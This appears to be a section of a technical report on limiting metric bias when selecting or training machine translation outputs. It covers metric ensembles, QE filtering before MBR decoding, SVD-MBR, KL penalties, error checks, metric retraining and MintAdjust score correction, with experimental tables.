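During decoding, a system can choose translations with several metrics at once, search a smaller pool of candidates, or reject candidates with known faults. Developers can also retrain the metric, and evaluators can correct its scores afterwards. Human ratings support only some of these remedies, and none of them fixes every error.

### Averaging ranks across several metrics

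A translation that one metric overrates may still score badly on others. Kovacs and colleagues exploit this with rank-average ensembles:

1. Rank all candidates under each metric, using the MBR average for a reference-based metric and the direct score for a QE metric.
2. Average each candidate's ranks.
3. Return the candidate with the lowest average rank.

In this invented example, three metrics score three candidates from 0 to 100.

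| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average score | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 62 | 60 | 73.3 | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 71 | 71.0 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| C | 66 | 70 | 68 | 68.0 | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |

Metric 1 scores A higher by such a wide margin that A has the highest average score. But B has the best average rank, because even a huge score can't place a candidate higher than first. Using ranks also means developers don't have to put the metrics on a common scale. However, ranks ignore margins. If A were the only candidate with the right meaning and only metric 1 detected this, the ensemble would still select B. A meaningless difference of 0.001 between two good candidates also counts as a full rank.

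Human raters found the output of the best ensemble of metrics significantly better than greedy output (p below 0.001), although not in every language pair. Choosing with a single metric had not generally beaten greedy decoding. The study tested many methods, which makes a chance result more likely, but a p-value this low would still pass the usual 5% threshold after a correction for 50 comparisons.

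How much an ensemble helps depends on how different the metrics' errors are. Suppose K metrics each have a correlation of r with quality and of c with one another. Their average score then has this correlation with quality:

r · √(K / (1 + (K − 1) · c))

With r = 0.3 and independent errors, c is r², or 0.09, and five metrics together reach a correlation of 0.58. With c = 0.75, the correlation that Pombal and colleagues measured between the segment scores of COMET and BLEURT, five metrics reach only 0.34, and adding more cannot raise this above 0.35. In the selection-error model, choosing the best of 100 candidates improves quality by 1.44 standard deviations with the five metrics that have independent errors, 0.84 with the five related ones, and 0.75 with a single metric. The correlation between metrics across candidates for one sentence may differ from the value measured for COMET and BLEURT.

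Related metrics can also outweigh the others in an ensemble. If the example included four more metrics closely related to metric 1, and they ranked the candidates the same way, A would win with an average rank of 1.57, against 1.71 for B. Adding metrics from the same family can therefore make an ensemble worse.

Ensembles require a lot of computation. With 128 samples used as both candidates and pseudo-references, five reference-based metrics require 81,920 scores per source segment. An ensemble also leaves fewer metrics for evaluation, since every metric in it has influenced which translation was chosen.

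### Combining metrics in a training reward

Developers can also mix metrics when training a model. Tan and colleagues reproduced MT-Zero-R1, a reinforcement learning method for translation, once with COMETKiwi-XL alone as the reward and once with COMETKiwi-XL combined with BLEU. The table compares the resulting 3-billion-parameter models with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size on English–Chinese text. MetricX scores closer to zero are better.

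| Method | BLEU | Remedy | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, one sample | 30.4 | 62.55 | -3.50 | 70.94 |
| Trained on COMETKiwi-XL | 22.9 | 60.61 | -3.97 | 69.79 |
| Trained on COMETKiwi-XL and BLEU | 34.3 | 61.95 | -3.50 | 71.98 |
| Qwen2.5, best of 8 by COMETKiwi-22 | 31.7 | 65.25 | -2.84 | 74.72 |

The model trained on COMETKiwi-XL alone scored worse than the ordinary model on all four metrics. Adding BLEU to the reward improved all four scores. The gain in BLEU is weak evidence because training had optimised it, but the gains in Remedy and MetricX are stronger evidence because neither was in the reward. The model trained on the mixed reward still scored worse than the ordinary model on Remedy, and choosing the best of eight samples gave better scores on every metric except BLEU.

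With COMETKiwi-XL alone, the results were different for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its Remedy score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size (66.36 against 64.59), but its BLEU score was much lower (27.8 against 35.2). Without human ratings, these scores do not show whether its translations were better or worse than the ordinary model's.

### Filtering with a QE metric before MBR decoding

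Using two metrics one after the other combines them with less computation. A QE metric scores all 128 candidates and keeps the best 32, and MBR decoding chooses among those. The first stage needs 128 QE scores and the second needs 32 · 32 = 1,024 comparisons, while full MBR decoding with 128 samples needs 16,384.

The two stages can correct each other's mistakes. A QE metric compares each candidate with the source, so it may reject invented content that many samples share. MBR decoding rejects an outlier that the QE metric overrates. The QE metric's task is also easier than in ordinary reranking, because it only has to keep a good candidate in the top quarter.

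However, filtering changes the pseudo-references. Suppose 8 of the 128 samples share a fault that the QE metric overrates. All eight pass the filter, and their share of the pool rises from 6% to 25%, so they raise one another's scores more in the second stage. Using the original 128 samples as pseudo-references for the 32 that remain avoids this, but takes 4,096 comparisons.

Raters have judged a related method, tuned reranking followed by MBR decoding, and its advantage over beam search depended on the translation model.

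### Removing noise from one metric's scores

MBR decoding can also use a single metric more cautiously. Its scores form a matrix with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* treats the main patterns in this matrix as agreement about quality and the rest as noise. The method, SVD-MBR, has four steps:

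1. Standardise the scores in the matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern multiplies one number per candidate by one number per pseudo-reference.
3. Keep only the largest k patterns, with k from 1 to 3, and rebuild the matrix from them.
4. Average each row as usual and return the candidate with the highest average.

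With k = 1, the ranking is the same as that of a weighted sum in which pseudo-references that fit the main pattern count more.

The main experiment used a model with 418 million parameters to translate English into German, with 256 candidates per sentence. The table shows how much the scores changed from ordinary MBR decoding with k = 2 and 256 pseudo-references.

| Utility metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | COMETKiwi |
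|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +0.17 | +0.18 | -0.06 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| COMET | -0.05 | +0.04 | +0.13 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| BLEU | -0.17 | -0.15 | -0.19 | -0.27 | -0.32 |

The gains with learned metrics are small. Ordinary MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered BLEU by 1.38 points compared with raw samples, and the stronger setting, k = 1, recovered only 0.56 of this. The method made every score worse when BLEU was the utility metric.

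SVD-MBR changed individual translations more than average scores. For "My water heater is set pretty low", ordinary MBR decoding with COMET chose a German sentence about a low water temperature, while SVD-MBR restored the word for "set". But with BLEU as the utility metric, SVD-MBR translated "duties or customs" as "Zölle oder Zölle", which repeats a word.

The method can only remove erratic scores. If a metric overrates a wrong-language candidate by the same amount against every pseudo-reference, that error is a simple pattern and can remain after filtering.

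More pseudo-references also reduce noise. In the same experiment, raising their number from 4 to 256 while keeping the 256 candidates fixed improved scores on every evaluation metric, whichever utility metric MBR decoding used. With chrF, for example, COMET rose from 73.6 to 75.7 and BLEU from 21.2 to 23.3. Adding pseudo-references, unlike adding candidates, does not introduce new faulty translations that MBR decoding could select.

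### Limiting the strength of optimisation

The simplest way to reduce metric bias is to choose from a smaller pool of candidate translations. This gives up some quality, but it takes less compute and makes rare faults much less likely to appear in the pool. Under the selection-error model, 32 candidates give about 64% of the quality gain of 1,000. A fault that occurs in one sample in 1,000 appears in 3% of pools of 32, compared with 63% of pools of 1,000.

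In Tan and colleagues' English–Chinese results, returns diminished quickly as the candidate pool grew. With their 14-billion-parameter model, the first eight candidates improved MetricX from -2.61 to -2.31, and the next 1,016 improved it only to -2.16. BLEU rose from 37.5 to 38.0 and then fell to 37.7. Neither metric is enough to identify the best pool size, which would require human ratings at several sizes.

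Another limit penalises outputs to which the original model assigns low probability. Tuned reranking does this by adding the weighted log-probability to the metric score. The penalty also affects good translations. For the German sentence about a foreseeable outbreak, the correct translation's log-probability was about 15 lower than that of the wrong literal one. Even with a weight of 0.01, the metric would have to score the correct translation at least 0.15 higher for it to win. A strong penalty therefore brings back the errors of beam search.

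Weighting the pseudo-references by the model's probabilities, by contrast, does not penalise improbable candidates. In the experiments with SVD-MBR, this variant raised COMET by 8.05 points over raw samples and lowered BLEU by 0.81. Ordinary MBR decoding raised COMET by 8.00 and lowered BLEU by 0.50, so the weighting did not reduce the mismatch between the two metrics.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty is usually β times the KL divergence from the original model. If p(y) is an output's original probability and R(y) its reward, the ideal trained model gives it a probability proportional to

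p(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

The smaller β is, the more rewards can change the model. Suppose a faulty output has a probability of one in a million and a reward one point higher than every other output's. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the model produces the faulty output almost every time. The right β depends on how much the metric overrates the fault, which developers seldom know beforehand.

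Liu and colleagues used a penalty with β = 0.01 alongside other safeguards, so their results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

### Checking for known errors

Some errors are easy to detect without a learned metric. A program can compare the numbers in the source and the candidate, identify the candidate's language and measure its length. The system can then exclude any candidate that fails a check, even if its metric score is high.

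These checks also make mistakes, as the number comparison in the COMET study did. An occasional false alarm matters little if other good candidates remain, but a difference in conventions, such as how to write the time, may cause a check to flag every good candidate for a sentence. Names are harder to check because their spelling may change between languages and a decoder has no human translation to compare them with.

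Liu and colleagues put checks into a training reward. An output in the wrong language gets -25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Any other output gets

MetricX score + 20 · alignment score

The alignment score is an F1 score based on pairs of source and translated words, which an embedding model matches by their meaning in context. If a source has 20 words, its translation has 25 and 18 pairs match, the score is 2 · 18 / (20 + 25) = 0.80. Adding an invented five-word clause lowers the score to 0.72 and the reward by 1.6 points, which would cancel a MetricX gain of up to 1.6 points from the added text.

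The full method improved average scores for two models besides the one discussed earlier:

| Model | spBLEU before | spBLEU after | XCOMET before | XCOMET after | MetricX before | MetricX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 | 14.25 | 54.06 | 57.90 | -11.79 | -10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 | 16.97 | 63.16 | 66.14 | -8.32 | -6.75 |

Qwen3-8B's translations into English were an exception to the average results: XCOMET rose from 83.88 to 84.77, but spBLEU fell from 29.22 to 28.59. The fall might reflect freer wording or remaining over-optimisation. The comparison also covers the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the checks alone helped.

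A check can itself become a target for optimisation. The alignment term can add up to 20 points, almost the whole range of MetricX. A literal translation usually aligns better than a good idiomatic one, so training might favour literal wording. Checks also catch only errors that someone has anticipated.

### Repairing the metric

Retraining can address faults that a simple program cannot detect. The most direct approach uses the metric's own failures:

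1. Choose or train translations with the current metric.
2. Have people rate the results, especially those with very high metric scores.
3. Add these ratings to the metric's training data and retrain it.
4. Repeat, because the new metric may have different faults.

Each round needs new human ratings. Artificial errors are cheaper but cover only the faults developers choose to imitate. When Amrhein and Sennrich added such errors to COMET's training data, the penalty for wrong numbers rose tenfold, but the translations improved much less.

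The second version of BLEURT, whose training data also included artificial bad examples, brought no consistent gain either. Compared with the first version, it reduced errors in MBR translations from German to English but not from English to German.

Kovacs and colleagues left adversarial training of metrics to future work. *RIVAL* has since applied iterative adversarial optimisation to reinforcement learning for translation. It also lists other defences against reward hacking, including ensembles of reward models, caps on the reward and warning signals that trigger intervention. A cap removes the incentive to pursue extreme scores, but a faulty translation can still reach the cap.

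Newer metrics may gradually learn from optimised translations anyway, since the human ratings from WMT 2025 cover some output from MBR decoding.

Another option is to train several copies of one metric from different random starting points and average their scores. Pombal and colleagues cite Kamigaito and colleagues (2024), who do this to make MBR decoding more reliable. Averaging reduces errors that arose by chance in training, but it cannot remove a fault that all the copies learned from the same data.

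### Correcting scores after optimisation

If a metric has already influenced a system, evaluators can try to estimate what it would have scored the translations without that influence. Pombal and colleagues do this with MintAdjust, which uses the normal relationship between metrics:

1. Identify the interfering metric, such as COMET-22, and choose several other metrics.
2. Take translations from one or more systems that no metric has optimised, and score every segment with all the metrics.
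3. Train a regression model to predict the interfering metric's score from the other scores.
4. Score the optimised system with the other metrics only, and let the regression model predict the missing score.
5. Average the predictions over all segments.

The correction does not use the COMET scores of the system under evaluation, so an inflated COMET score has no direct effect on the result. The correction also needs no human ratings. In the main test, the regression model was a random forest that averaged the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees.

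Pombal and colleagues tested the method on Tower-v2, a system from WMT 2024 that had used MBR decoding with COMET. It had come first for all 11 language pairs in the automatic rankings, but not in the human ones. They trained the regression model on greedy translations from the same system, with chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX as the other metrics. They then compared Tower-v2 with its competitors. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy at system level and the share of correctly ordered translation pairs at segment level. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

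| Method | System level, all | System level, strong systems | Segment level, all | Segment level, strong systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 | 0.497 | 0.451 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.487 | 0.439 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.496 | 0.446 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 | – | – |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.455 |

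The correction raised accuracy over all systems only from 0.8277 to 0.8278. It helped slightly more against strong systems, but that test had at most three comparisons per language pair.

The choice of input metrics mattered more. With only reference-based inputs, accuracy over all systems rose to 0.851, and training on the other systems' translations raised it to 0.866. With only lexical inputs, accuracy fell to 0.607. Part of the gain does not depend on the correction, since AutoRank also improved, to 0.834, with only reference-based metrics. Pombal and colleagues compared these versions on the same test data, so the best result needs to be confirmed on new data.

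MintAdjust assumes that the evaluator knows which metric interfered and that the other metrics are less biased. If the other metrics share COMET's error, the prediction will too. The correction can also remove a real improvement that only COMET detects. Training MintAdjust on another system's translations is less of a problem. It reached an accuracy of 0.826 when trained only on Claude's translations, so evaluators don't need an unoptimised version of the system they are evaluating.

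### What other metrics can still show

Evaluators can exclude the metric used for selection from the final evaluation and report several others, as Tan and colleagues did. The metrics should come from different families. In the Tower-v2 test, replacing COMET with XCOMET or MetricX did not improve the ranking, even though MBR decoding had used neither.

Independence alone is not enough, as chrF's poor result shows. Lexical metrics can also miss real gains. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU or chrF++, no matter how many candidates they used. But annotators scored the best of 1,024 translations from the 7-billion-parameter model above single translations from the 14-billion-parameter model.

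Lexical metrics are more useful for finding problems than for ranking systems. BLEU fell both when decoding with BLEURT produced better German translations and when decoding with COMETKiwi produced Icelandic translations full of Chinese. Since BLEU can fall whether translations improve or get worse, a fall is a reason to read the output. The segments to read first are those where the optimised metric rose and an unrelated metric fell.

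Evaluators can also correct for errors that a metric is known to miss before comparing systems. Liu and colleagues did this for output in the wrong language and also reported the share of outputs in the requested language. Without this correction, a system could raise its average score by answering in a language it writes better than the requested one.

### When people need to judge

Automatic scores may be enough to discard a system that copies the source or writes in the wrong language. Human evaluation is needed to support a claim that a metric-optimised system beats ordinary decoding, especially with a strong translation model. It is also needed when unrelated metrics disagree, or when a method is applied to a language or type of text where nobody has checked the metric.

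The comparison should include greedy or beam search output from the same model. Otherwise, a better translation model could explain the gain. The same person should rate all versions of a segment, as in the study by Kovacs and colleagues. Rating translations chosen from candidate pools of several sizes would show where improvement stops.

Small evaluations can detect only large differences. If ratings are as noisy as in Tencent's trial and a different annotator rates each translation once, this noise alone gives the difference between two systems a standard error of about 3.1 points over 50 segments and 1.1 points over 400. A two-point gain on 50 segments would therefore be weak evidence that one system is better.

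Developers cannot have people rate every experiment at this scale, so they still need metrics for routine decisions. Pombal and colleagues also note that too few human ratings exist to study other forms of interference, such as preference optimisation.
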